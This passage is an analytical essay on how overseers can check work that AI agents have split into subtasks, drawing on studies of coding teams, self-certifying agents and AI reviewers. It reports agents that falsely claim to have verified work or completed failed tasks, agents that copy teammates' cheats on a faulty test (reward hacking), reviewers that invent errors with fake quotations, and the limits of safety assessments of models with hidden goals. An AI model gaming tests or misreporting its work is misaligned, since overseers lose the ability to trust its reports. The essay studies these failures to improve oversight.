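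A correct proof may still lack qualities its users want. After the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres, mathematicians on the original project tried to clean up the code. Avigad and colleagues say it was better to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI. They think the code for Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value either, because few people doubted the theorem and the code is hard to build on. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library meant for other mathematicians to reuse, which the company says required clean abstractions and stable interfaces across some 16 million lines. The kernel doesn't test for either, so someone has to judge them in the library as a whole.

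### When evidence about the parts carries over

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, study when test results for components justify confidence in the system they form. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods often assume component results justify this confidence. The inference holds only if each component behaves the same once embedded in the system and somebody has specified how the components interact.

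AI agents make both conditions harder to meet. An agent with memory may behave differently from week to week even if nobody has updated it. It may also choose new tools and sources while it works, or gain untested helpers. Outputs that are valid separately can conflict when combined. Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such systems behave, but could support narrower ones, such as claims about a mission with defined limits.

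MAKER comes close to meeting both conditions. Every call starts afresh with the same kind of input, so a random sample of steps was a good guide to the full run, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, which was exceptional. The steps interact only by passing on a move and the disk positions in a fixed format.

Lean proofs fully meet both conditions as far as correctness goes. A theorem doesn't change when another proof uses it, and its statement specifies everything the other proof may rely on.

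Verification-aware planning only partly meets them. Its tests run on the actual outputs during the real task, so no one has to assume that a worker behaves as it did in an earlier trial. But if the output is software, it will later run on inputs that the tests did not include. The planner also specifies the names and formats of the data that the pieces exchange, but it may not fully specify what the data means.

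Some everyday work, such as converting thousands of a company's invoices into one currency at fixed rates, consists of independent steps whose results are simply added together. An overseer who has good checks on the conversions and a complete list of invoices gains little from reading the final report.

Many other tasks don't meet all the conditions. A component of a website may be fast in its own test and slow when it shares a database with twenty others. Contracts and research reports usually don't meet the conditions because nobody can list in advance all the ways their clauses or pieces of evidence bear on each other. The subscription review has the same problem. The company could tell its workers how to count service accounts, but only after somebody noticed that those accounts matter.

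## Which failures each check finds in software built by AI agents

People who want better subtask checks and people who want an added layer of checks disagree partly about facts, namely which failures get past the subtask checks and what exposes them. Software is the best place to look because most other work has nothing as close to a right answer as the *hidden tests* that come with many programming benchmarks. These are automatic tests of the finished program that the agents never see. An agent may report that every piece works, and researchers can then run hundreds of these tests to find out what the program does.

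### Work that gets lost between agents

Li and colleagues, who described the package with no core module, gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code. Each agent did each task twice, once alone and once with the option of starting helpers that worked in parallel, for a total of 2,124 runs. With helpers, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens and usually took longer. The benefit depended on the size of the job. On the longest tasks, Claude Code solved 6 of 28 with helpers and 2 without. On small repairs to existing programs, its success rate fell from 83% to 59% when it could use helpers.

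The researchers read the complete records of all 1,062 runs with helpers, each alongside the record of the same agent doing the same task alone. They found 804 problems in 650 of the runs with helpers.

| Where the problem arose | Problems | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | 33.2% | One agent overwrites another's part of the product (120) |
| Managing the helpers | 233 | 29.0% | A helper stops before it has finished (128) |
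| Dividing the work | 229 | 28.5% | So many helpers that the time or budget runs out (154) |
| Passing on information | 75 | 9.3% | A second attempt repeats the first without using its results (25) |

Few of these problems arose because someone divided the task badly or forgot to say how the parts connect, which are the usual worries about decomposition. In 39 of the 804, no agent was responsible for a necessary piece, or a helper's instructions left out a requirement. In 5, the agents had not agreed how their pieces would connect. Far more often, helpers ran out of time or overwrote one another's files. An overseer could probably avoid many of these problems without adding a check by giving each agent its own copy of the files and a realistic deadline.

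A problem during the work does not always make the final product fail, though. In one run, a helper replaced files that the main agent had already written and built. The main agent noticed, spent time sorting out the mixed files, and delivered a program that passed its official test.

In one of the five cases without an agreed connection, a file library, one agent returned permissions as an integer and another expected a string. Each helper agent had received a list of files to write but no complete description of how the functions would work. Some of the tests also assumed different inputs from those the functions took. The first test run on the joined library exposed the mismatch, producing nine failures, and the main agent then had to reconcile the pieces. Comparing the functions with the tests could have exposed it before the pieces were joined.

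Another run ended before the main agent joined the helpers' work. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. It wrote the shared code first, and after 17.5 minutes it handed 22 commands to 20 helpers in a single batch. It then waited for the whole batch because it assumed helpers could run for two hours. Two helpers reported back within ten minutes, but the main agent did nothing with their results, and the deadline stopped the other 18. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests. One command's helper had written nothing, so running that command returned "unrecognized command".

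Almost any check would have caught the missing command. A subtask check would have found no code for it, and a final reviewer could have noticed the gap by running each command once. The main agent had planned to integrate and test the program but ran out of time before it could start. Whichever check an overseer prefers, someone has to reserve time for it before the work begins.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu and colleagues describe a missing connection between parts of a program built by different agents. They had a team of agents build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a helper. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack, its record of which functions are currently running, but no agent provided that access. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that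 the team failed, and 69 of those tests depended on that access.

Coding agents have similar trouble with large existing systems. *LoLBench* (2026) analysed the failures of 28 agents on such systems and found that the main cause was missing context from other modules. The agents typically changed only some of the files that needed changing.

Better instructions help with all this, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), a single agent with the most complete instructions passed 88.6% of the tests on 51 tasks. When separate agents wrote the pieces from the same instructions, the combined programs passed 58.2%. With much less detailed instructions, the single agent passed 66.0% and the combined programs passed 36.5%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points.

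The same study comes closest to testing a consistency check on software. A program compared the structure of the pieces and counted conflicts between them. It found an average of 1.5 conflicts per task with the less complete instructions and 1.0 with the most complete ones. The paper concludes that such conflicts reliably signal inadequate instructions, but a conflict alone doesn't show that the instructions were to blame, since conflicts also occurred with the most complete ones.

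### Checks that never reach the user

Lyu and colleagues also measured how much helpers improve a program. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without helpers on 60 random tasks, and repeated half of the comparison with two later models. Helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain is visible only across many tasks. An agent working alone did as well or better for the same money.

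Helpers made more difference on 16 hard tasks in which the agent had to rebuild an existing program and could run the original for comparison. The researchers read 17 solo runs on these tasks by hand, and all of them had ended right after a narrow check passed. One agent rebuilding a database tool never connected its program to a working database. Another, rebuilding a typing tutor, merged error messages with ordinary output before comparing the two programs, so it didn't notice that its own program sent errors to the wrong place. This mistake accounted for 56 to 75 failed tests per run.

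The researchers then added one sentence to the solo agent's instructions. It told the agent to try the original program's commands, options and input formats before writing anything, record the results, and check each recorded behaviour before finishing.

| Model | Tests passed alone | Gain from helpers (extra cost) | Gain from the added sentence (extra cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points (275%) | 6.7 points (50%) |
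| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points (291%) | 0.8 points (5%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points (176%) | −1.5 points (−9%) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered most of the average gain from helpers at a fraction of the cost. This supports the view that careful checking by the worker can replace a more elaborate setup. But the average gain came largely from a few tasks with very large gains, and the median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for helpers. The sentence barely helped the later models. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before it stopped, so a reminder may have made little difference.

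The sentence also depends on the agent having an original program to try. On four hard tasks with only a written specification, Lyu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification before stopping. It scored lower on all four than without the instruction. Outside tests helped on another task with only a written specification. The researchers let the agents see 93 of its 461 hidden tests and scored the agents on the rest. The solo agent's score rose from 71.5% to 86.7%, level with the teams.

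An agent can check its work thoroughly and still check the wrong thing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a user keeps adding requirements to the same program. One agent does all the work, but each new requirement resembles a subtask that has to fit with the earlier ones. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either left out a relevant check of what the user would actually do or tested a substitute, such as an internal function. For example, an internal routine for merging data can pass its test while the live service keeps using the old behaviour. The researchers looked for this only in failed runs, so the figure doesn't show how often agents skipped the same check and still succeeded.

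Other studies found the same weakness. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), reviewers attributed 52% of failures on integration tasks to insufficient verification. One agent wrote a script to email an alert about products running low. The email went out and five of seven tests passed, but the script listed three products instead of six, and the agent never compared the list with the required result. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), some failures came from new code that was correct but never ran. Such errors made up 4% to 11% of failures for the models the paper singles out.

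These results partly resolve the dispute about subtask checks. A test of one requirement can start where the user starts, with the rest of the program running. Its author might call it a better subtask check, but it also tests the assembled output against part of the original goal, as a final review does. The 75.3% figure supports such tests under either name, but it doesn't support more tests of isolated pieces.

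### One broken piece can hide the others

In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents build ten web applications from a university course, using ten ways of organising the work. An automatic grader tried out each application in a browser, called its interfaces and inspected its code. The agents then had two more rounds to respond to the grader's reports.

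The researchers sorted 1,440 failed checks by cause. More than half failed because of missing features or incomplete logic, such as an account deletion that left the user's messages behind. A good subtask check could find faults like these if somebody had turned the requirement into a test. Another 11% failed because an earlier step was broken. If one agent breaks its contract and users can't log in or accept a friend request, nobody can test the chat, even if another agent built it correctly. One broken step blocked as many as 14 later checks, and such cascades occurred in 39% of the runs.

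A final reviewer of such an application would see a long list of failures and might conclude that most of the team had done poor work. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not what to fix. The grader in the study by Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by working out which features depended on which and sending the teams a list with the most important root causes first. By the third round, 94.7% of the teams' scores were higher than in the first. But the same grader wrote the comments and set the scores, so the teams were in effect learning what they would be graded on. Comments from an ordinary reviewer would probably help less.

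How the teams divided the work also affected their scores, and the best division depended on the project. For a system that tracks a company's equipment, teams in which each agent built a complete feature scored 82.4 out of 100. Teams that split the visible pages from the server code scored 57.2, because approving a request involves both. For a system that manages user permissions, teams that split the pages from the server code scored slightly higher, at 96.3 against 94.1.

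Teams that wrote acceptance tests before any code averaged 83.3 across the projects, while teams whose work had to pass a reviewer afterwards averaged 73.5. This is only weak evidence for early tests over late review, because just two of the four agents on the reviewed teams contributed code, and teams whose members simply swapped roles each round also averaged 83.3.

Some faults arise because components disagree about shared information, with no single broken step. For example, the part of a program that stores a drawing and the part that displays it may hold different versions. Feng and colleagues attributed 32.4% of final failures to such disagreements on tasks that no model could complete, compared with 2.6% on tasks that at least one model completed. Fixing one component can leave the disagreement in place, even if the fix passes its own test. A consistency check that compared the components'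 versions of shared information at the same moment seems well suited to finding these disagreements, but Feng and colleagues did not test one.

Speed can fail in a similar way. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a team was rebuilding a library for QUIC, a protocol for sending data over the internet, and one helper added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. The delay affected 91 hidden tests, but 37 of them passed when the researchers ran them one at a time. Tests that checked only whether each call eventually gave the right answer could therefore have missed part of the problem. The team passed 68% of the tests, compared with 97% for the same model working alone, though the team had also left part of the protocol unfinished.

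### Repairs that break working parts

A subtask check doesn't cover changes made to the piece after the check. Lyu and colleagues found that in 7 of the 70 runs in which helpers wrote code, the main agent later edited a helper's module and broke something. They counted 12 such edits, and after each one, at least five hidden tests that had been passing failed. The edits broke 197 tests in total, 108 of which never passed again.

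The clearest example comes from a compiler for Solidity, a language for writing blockchain programs. The main agent added an error check that wrongly rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line contains one, so the compiler began to refuse valid programs. The agent then ran 27 tests, which all passed, but each used a one-line program that could not trigger the fault. This is a small case of correlated support, because the tests all relied on the assumption that a program fits on one line, and together they provided little more evidence than a single test.

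Lyu and colleagues later gave the broken compiler to four new sessions that had no memory of the earlier conversation. All four wrote their own multi-line programs, ran into the fault within 4 to 38 minutes and corrected it. They found it because they tried different inputs from the original agent. They were no better informed than that agent, and two of them worked alone.

The original agent's habit was common. In 12 team runs, agents re-checked 85% of the edits to code that several features shared, but about half of those re-checks only reran a stored set of inputs. The researchers found 30 occasions on which at least five tests stopped passing and did not recover soon. On 11 of these, a stored set showed no difference from the original program while hidden tests were failing, and these 11 accounted for 54% of the lost tests. Stored inputs still have some value, because losses were less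 frequent after a broad re-check than after none, although most of that difference came from one task.

Fixing reported faults carries the same risk. In one project in the study by Ren and colleagues, a team repaired profile editing and some documentation in its last round but damaged user search, friend requests and message sending, and its score fell from 80.9 to 66.0. Feng and colleagues found that 11.4% of requirements that had once worked failed at a later check. When a stage of the work failed and the user reported the problem, the agent got everything working again within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. When an agent repaired the requirement in question, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

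Errors also tend to persist. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* covers long chains of requests in which each request builds on the code left by the last. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those repairs came within one or two requests. An overseer who checks only at the end is therefore likely to find old faults with a lot of later work built on them.

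Reports of failure help overall. In the study by Feng and colleagues, models completed 40.3% of the tasks when the user stated every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the user gave the same requirements in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures along the way. So checking the whole program repeatedly is worthwhile, as long as each check covers the parts that worked before and tries some new inputs.

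### Seven failures against three checks

The table combines this evidence with the results from books, documents and work records. "Study" means that in at least one study, the check, or something close to it, exposed such a failure. It doesn't mean the check usually succeeds. "Argument" means there is a good reason to expect the result but no direct test.

| Failure | Final review | Consistency check | Deep audit |
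|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong split | Finds it (study) | Misses it, unless a piece refers to what is missing (argument) | Finds it (study) |
| Lost global property | Finds it (study) | Misses it (argument) | Unknown |
| Interface mismatch | Finds it (study) | Finds it (study) | Finds it (study) |
| Contradiction | Finds it (study) | Finds it (study, in documents) | Finds it (study) |
| Inherited error | Finds it (study) | Misses it (argument) | Finds it (study, single cases) |
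| Correlated support | Finds it (study, one case) | Misses it (argument) | Finds it (study, one case) |
| Hidden process fault | Misses it (argument) | Unknown | Finds it (study) |

The final review column shows what a final review can find when it is done very well. Most of its software entries rest on hidden tests or on a grader with a detailed list of requirements, prepared by people who knew what the program should do and had time to write hundreds of questions. A manager who opens the finished program for an hour will find fewer faults.

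The evidence on deep audits also comes from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues could see the official test results and a second run of the same task, which an ordinary auditor would not have. They read every run with helpers, so their work shows what complete records reveal but not how well a small random sample would do. The evidence on inherited errors is mostly individual traces, such as the four-hop question. Richard and colleagues argue that an error gains authority from each agent that passes it on, which would make it harder to question later, but they don't measure this.

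Consistency checks have the least evidence from software. Only *The Specification Gap* tests one directly, through its conflict counts. Consistency checks are expected to miss the shared mistakes and omissions described earlier.

Some process faults appear only in the records. In one run, two helpers kept their test files in the same temporary folder. One deleted and recreated the folder while the other was working, and the second carried on testing with the wrong files. The finished program may show no sign of this. Other process faults leave evidence in the product. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) reports that agents responsible for a whole repair, from set-up to testing, often wrote trivial tests that simply passed. A reviewer has to read those tests, not just the pass marks, to see that they check nothing.

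### Why reports and research may differ

Parts that don't fit together are easier to notice in code than in prose, because the code often stops working. In the subscription review, one worker might count everyone with a licence as a user while another counts only people who logged in this month. A program that mixed up these definitions might crash or fail a test, but a report that mixed them up would still read well. Final review therefore has an advantage in software that it lacks elsewhere, and comparing the pieces may matter more for a report than the table suggests.

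Reports also lack an original to compare with. The added instruction worked for GPT-5.6 Sol because the agent could run the original program on any input and see the correct output. The result on written specifications, where the added instruction made the work worse, is a better guide to research and office work.

Other differences make software look worse than it should. Many of the problems Li and colleagues found came from tight deadlines and agents writing to the same files. Ten analysts writing sections in separate documents won't overwrite one another's work. Research may also be easier to divide. Lyu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research tasks do.

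The largest gap concerns correlated support, where several pieces of evidence rely on the same assumption. Each hidden test checks whether a program does one particular thing, and the final score adds up the results. A research conclusion depends on how pieces of evidence combine, which no compiler test suite measures. The 27 one-line programs show that a set of checks can share a blind spot, but somebody could test for that one by typing a second line. If ten papers on an AI model's hidden goals all rely on the same mistaken theory, there may be no equally simple experiment that reveals the mistake.

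## Whether a reviewer can judge a whole that is too large to read

Overseers usually split a task because nobody can judge the whole directly, yet a final reviewer is expected to do that. A rater can read a whole novel, but nobody can read a thousand research papers or a program of several million lines before approving it. A reviewer of something that large has to rely on summaries, the workers' own reports or the results of the subtask checks, even though the review should be testing those same sources.

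### Faults in the pieces and faults in combining them

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this problem in AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this assessment could be badly overconfident even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

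One reason is that a single study may contain an undetected error, which they call an output-level failure. The other is correlated support, which they call an aggregation-level failure. Better subtask checks can reduce errors within studies, but not errors in combining them.

Even checks on single studies may be weak, because many research judgements have no clear standard of correctness and people get some of them systematically wrong. For example, experts may disagree even about a subtask such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new model. Splitting the work still helps if each judgement is easier than the original one, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question whether this holds for safety research.

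Training can leave an agent with the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice 60 of them. If training removed exactly those 60, the agent would be much better, but reviewers would notice none of the remaining 40. Real training is less precise, but the errors that survive it will tend to be ones that people miss. A final reviewer with the same blind spots as the people who gave the feedback will miss them too.

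Agents also make mistakes that reviewers might not think to look for, such as naming the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may feel pressure to hurry because agents produce work quickly.

People also make serious errors of judgement, and science often corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light, until experiments and the theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that correction takes time, and that a developer could release a dangerous model because of an optimistic assessment before anyone finds the error. Their argument is weaker when mistakes are found quickly and do limited harm. For example, if the subscription review is wrong, the company will probably find out within a few billing cycles.

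### Ten studies and one assumption

A small calculation shows how much a combination error can matter. Suppose an AI system passes ten safety studies, each of which always passes a safe system and passes an unsafe one half the time. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system would pass all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the evidence favours safety by 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, for instance that a model with a hidden goal would reveal it under a certain kind of questioning. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case all ten studies would pass the system regardless. An unsafe system now passes them all with probability

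0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.101,

so the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. If the overseer began with even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is now about 9%, not 0.1%.

More studies of the same type barely help. Even a hundred would leave the ratio at about 10 to 1, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false. Adding one study that didn't depend on the assumption would double the ratio to about 20 to 1. To get even 500 to 1 from the original ten studies, the overseer would have to be 99.9% sure of the assumption.

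A consistency check could reveal the problem only if the studies stated their assumptions and somebody compared those assumptions as well as the results.

A deep audit could trace one study back to the assumption, but the auditor would have to read at least one other study to see that they share it. The most useful record would be that of the task in which an agent combined the ten results, because it leads to all of them. That task may be one among thousands, so a random sample would probably miss it unless the overseer made such tasks more likely to be picked.

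Final review has an advantage here because the reviewer has to decide whether ten studies that each passed their checks justify the conclusion. Without reading every page, a good reviewer can ask what single mistake would make all ten wrong. But the reviewer has to know the field well enough to think of the answer, and one who takes the mistaken assumption for granted won't question it. Bowkis and colleagues list biases shared by human reviewers as a separate source of correlation, alongside common training for the agents and common methods.

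Comparing studies in pairs can also miss the dependence. Suppose an unsafe system passes each of three studies half the time and any two of them a quarter of the time, as it would if the studies were independent. It could still pass the third whenever it passes two. It would then pass all three a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, and the evidence for safety would be 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Safety engineers have proposed drawing networks that record which evidence depends on what, which helps with connections that somebody already knows about.

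### Agents that certify their own work

The easiest way to review a large product is to ask the agent that made it whether it is finished, but the agent may say yes when the work has failed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read all 45 failed attempts by an agent running on Kimi K3 at a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and in every report it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test, and each time the work later failed an official test on that point.

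One task was to design a game-console chip whose video output had to match a reference exactly. The agent fixed several defects, then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 from its own model of the console and took the match as proof of success. When the software running the agent prompted it to check again, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison. The official grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different setup, the same AI model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

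A second check by the same agent adds little if it relies on the same evidence. The prompt to re-check appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it didn't decide the result in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read closely.

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in agents that control robot arms. In simulation, Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. The paper's figures imply that both agents also claimed completion in nearly every successful episode, so a claim was weak evidence of success. Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of all episodes and about 74% of those it claimed to complete. For Codex, the figures were 72% and 78%.

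The researchers then showed the final camera images from 23 of the 30 tasks to a fresh judge, a model with no memory of the attempt. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, using only images that the agents had already received. Codex's judge was the same model as Codex, so the improvement didn't come from greater ability. Codex had made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again. But a judge that rejected every claim would also catch all the false ones, so an overseer who uses a fresh judge should measure how often it rejects real successes too.

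Checking the individual movements helped less. In a separate test, Bai and colleagues had software check each grasp and placement and report failures to the agent. The agent still claimed completion in 13 of 16 failed episodes, compared with 14 of 16 without these checks, and its success rate stayed the same. The samples are small, but the result makes sense, because a robot can grasp and place every object successfully and still not have done what the user asked.

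### Cheating that survives rejection

Another possible advantage of a fresh judge is that it hasn't picked up the team's habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test. The agents could pass this test only by cheating in a way their instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

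When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

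In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 workers who saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the rejected code may have shown workers how to pass it. An overseer who rejects a piece should therefore consider removing it from the shared files.

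Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In a separate comparison, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when it showed no verdict. A final review comes after the subtask checks have accepted the pieces, so a cheat may already have spread by then.

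Handing the work to a new agent removed most of the influence of an accepted cheat. Agents who had seen one cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and studied workers, not reviewers. Still, it seems sensible to give reviewers the work without the team's record of what it has accepted.

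This kind of copying also weakens the assumption that errors in different pieces are independent. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so a hundred pieces from such a network could share the same fault.

### Fewer errors found in longer documents

The studies of stories and financial documents mentioned earlier found that reviewers miss more as a text gets longer, even when they have access to all of it. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each of 375 documents, then asked AI models to list every inconsistency they could find.

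| Type of document | Average length in tokens | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on employment and economic trends | 10,000 | 87% | 88% |
| Credit reports on planned bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 71% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 61% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% |
| Disclosures by cities and other bond issuers | 123,000 | 43% | 40% |

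These documents differ in more than length, and GPT-5 did better on the company filings than on the much shorter credit reports. Both models' detection rate still fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens, after allowing for the type of document and inconsistency. The models had room to report more inconsistencies, so they had missed the ones they left out.

Studies of code have found the same pattern. *WitnessGym* (2026) measured whether agents could prove a bug existed by writing a test that exposed it. For bugs in which a condition was reversed, the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 80% to 52% as the chain of program steps leading to the bug got longer. Every agent in the study declined in this way. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), the security flaws that general coding agents missed tended to be in longer files than the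 flaws they found. *RepoDebug* (2025) found that older models did worse even when the code grew only from under 500 tokens to between 500 and 1,000.

Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Lovering and colleagues also tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real errors, mostly in long tables. The best models found only 7% to 11% of these errors. The models did better on 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency. GPT-5 found 12 of those 25 inconsistencies. On 50 research papers, 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions were real inconsistencies that the authors had missed.

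Evidence about people is thinner. Experts told the researchers that checking the tables in similar financial reports takes four hours on average. When experts judged whether the inconsistencies GPT-5 suggested in the financial and general documents were real, they initially agreed with one another on only 58.8% of them, so it can be hard to confirm an error even after a model has pointed it out. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *FindTheFlaws* that experts beat the best models of the time at detecting flaws in some collections of difficult solutions. None of these studies gave people the same type of document at different lengths, so they can't show whether human reviewers get worse faster or more slowly than models as documents get longer.

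A reviewer may also fail without giving any sign of it. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 in six larger ones. In the larger batches it also reported errors that didn't exist, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and quotations for them.

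The larger batches held eight papers each and one of the small ones held seven, so size alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address and may have failed to open some. Either way, the overseer received a confident report on papers the model probably hadn't read. Parekh and colleagues recommend having a program search the source for every quotation in a review. That search would have exposed these inventions at once, but it wouldn't show what the reviewer had missed.

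### More than one reviewer

One response to these results is to use several reviewers who make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI systems found 71, and all eleven together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from using different systems.

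In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best model found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. If the six had missed errors independently, their separate detection rates would have given a combined rate above 99%. Reviewers' verdicts can therefore suffer from the same problem as the ten safety studies. Some of the shared misses may not be the reviewers' fault, though, because 7 of 40 planted errors checked by hand were judged doubtful or not errors at all.

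In Litvak's study, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, the researchers deleted a paper's statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported, and no system flagged its absence. This is worrying because final review is supposed to catch requirements that nobody was given. A reviewer who works from a list of what the finished product must contain should do better than one who is told only to look for mistakes.

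People seem more likely than AI systems to comment on a work as a whole. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same conference papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether it was new. AI systems wrote most of the comments on claims, experiments and mathematics. An overseer could let models search for specific errors and leave people more time to judge the whole.

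Neither study measured how many false alarms the systems raised in addition to the planted errors they found. An overseer who combines several reviewers gets all of their false alarms.

### Stronger reviewers and shorter passages

How many errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction to review astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Newer models will probably find more than either. But workers usually improve at the same time as reviewers, and if the worker and reviewer are copies of one model, they may share blind spots.

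Overseers can also split the review itself. With GPT-5.5, Nguyen and colleagues found that reading a paper in one pass caught 59.8% of the planted errors, while a system that read one passage at a time and kept a running summary of definitions and claims caught 71.6%. But dividing the review doesn't always help. Another system, run on a cheaper model, gave each section to a separate agent and caught 20.7%, while the same model caught 31.0% when it read the paper in one pass. The multi-agent system reports only a few high-priority comments, which partly explains its low score.

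A reviewer who splits the work in this way is decomposing it again. The running summary can leave out details that turn out to matter, as the book summaries did. For a product much longer than a research paper, the final reviewer may be judging mostly summaries.

### Going back to the sources

Access to sources helps a reviewer catch faults that aren't visible in the product. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts containing financial figures and could look up lines in the companies' original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The drafts were small, and a reviewer of a large product would have to choose what to look up.

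Zubeldia and colleagues tested this on citations. Their own system had to retrieve and read the cited papers. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, slightly fewer than the best systems that didn't have to retrieve anything. The researchers suggest that models have already learned more of the machine learning literature than of the astrophysics literature. Retrieval may therefore matter most for new or private material, such as the contracts and workbooks in most office reviews.

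Errors in a source can mislead everyone who uses it. Semnani and colleagues found that contradictions in Wikipedia had carried over into 7.3% of the examples in one set of fact-checking questions built from it.

### A few results that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing a large body of research into something reviewers could read in full, a method they call compactification. An agent would periodically produce a small number of new research outputs that carry as much as possible of what the original research found. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these outputs alone, and the outputs would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People would have much less to check and fewer pieces of evidence to combine.

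This differs from asking an agent to pick the ten most important papers, which would leave reviewers relying on the agent's choice. But the proposed score measures only how well the short version reproduces the original conclusions. If a thousand papers share a false assumption, a short version that leads to the same false conclusions will score highly. The short version helps mainly because a reader is more likely to notice the assumption in a handful of papers than in a thousand. The reviewer could then ask for a new experiment that doesn't depend on it.

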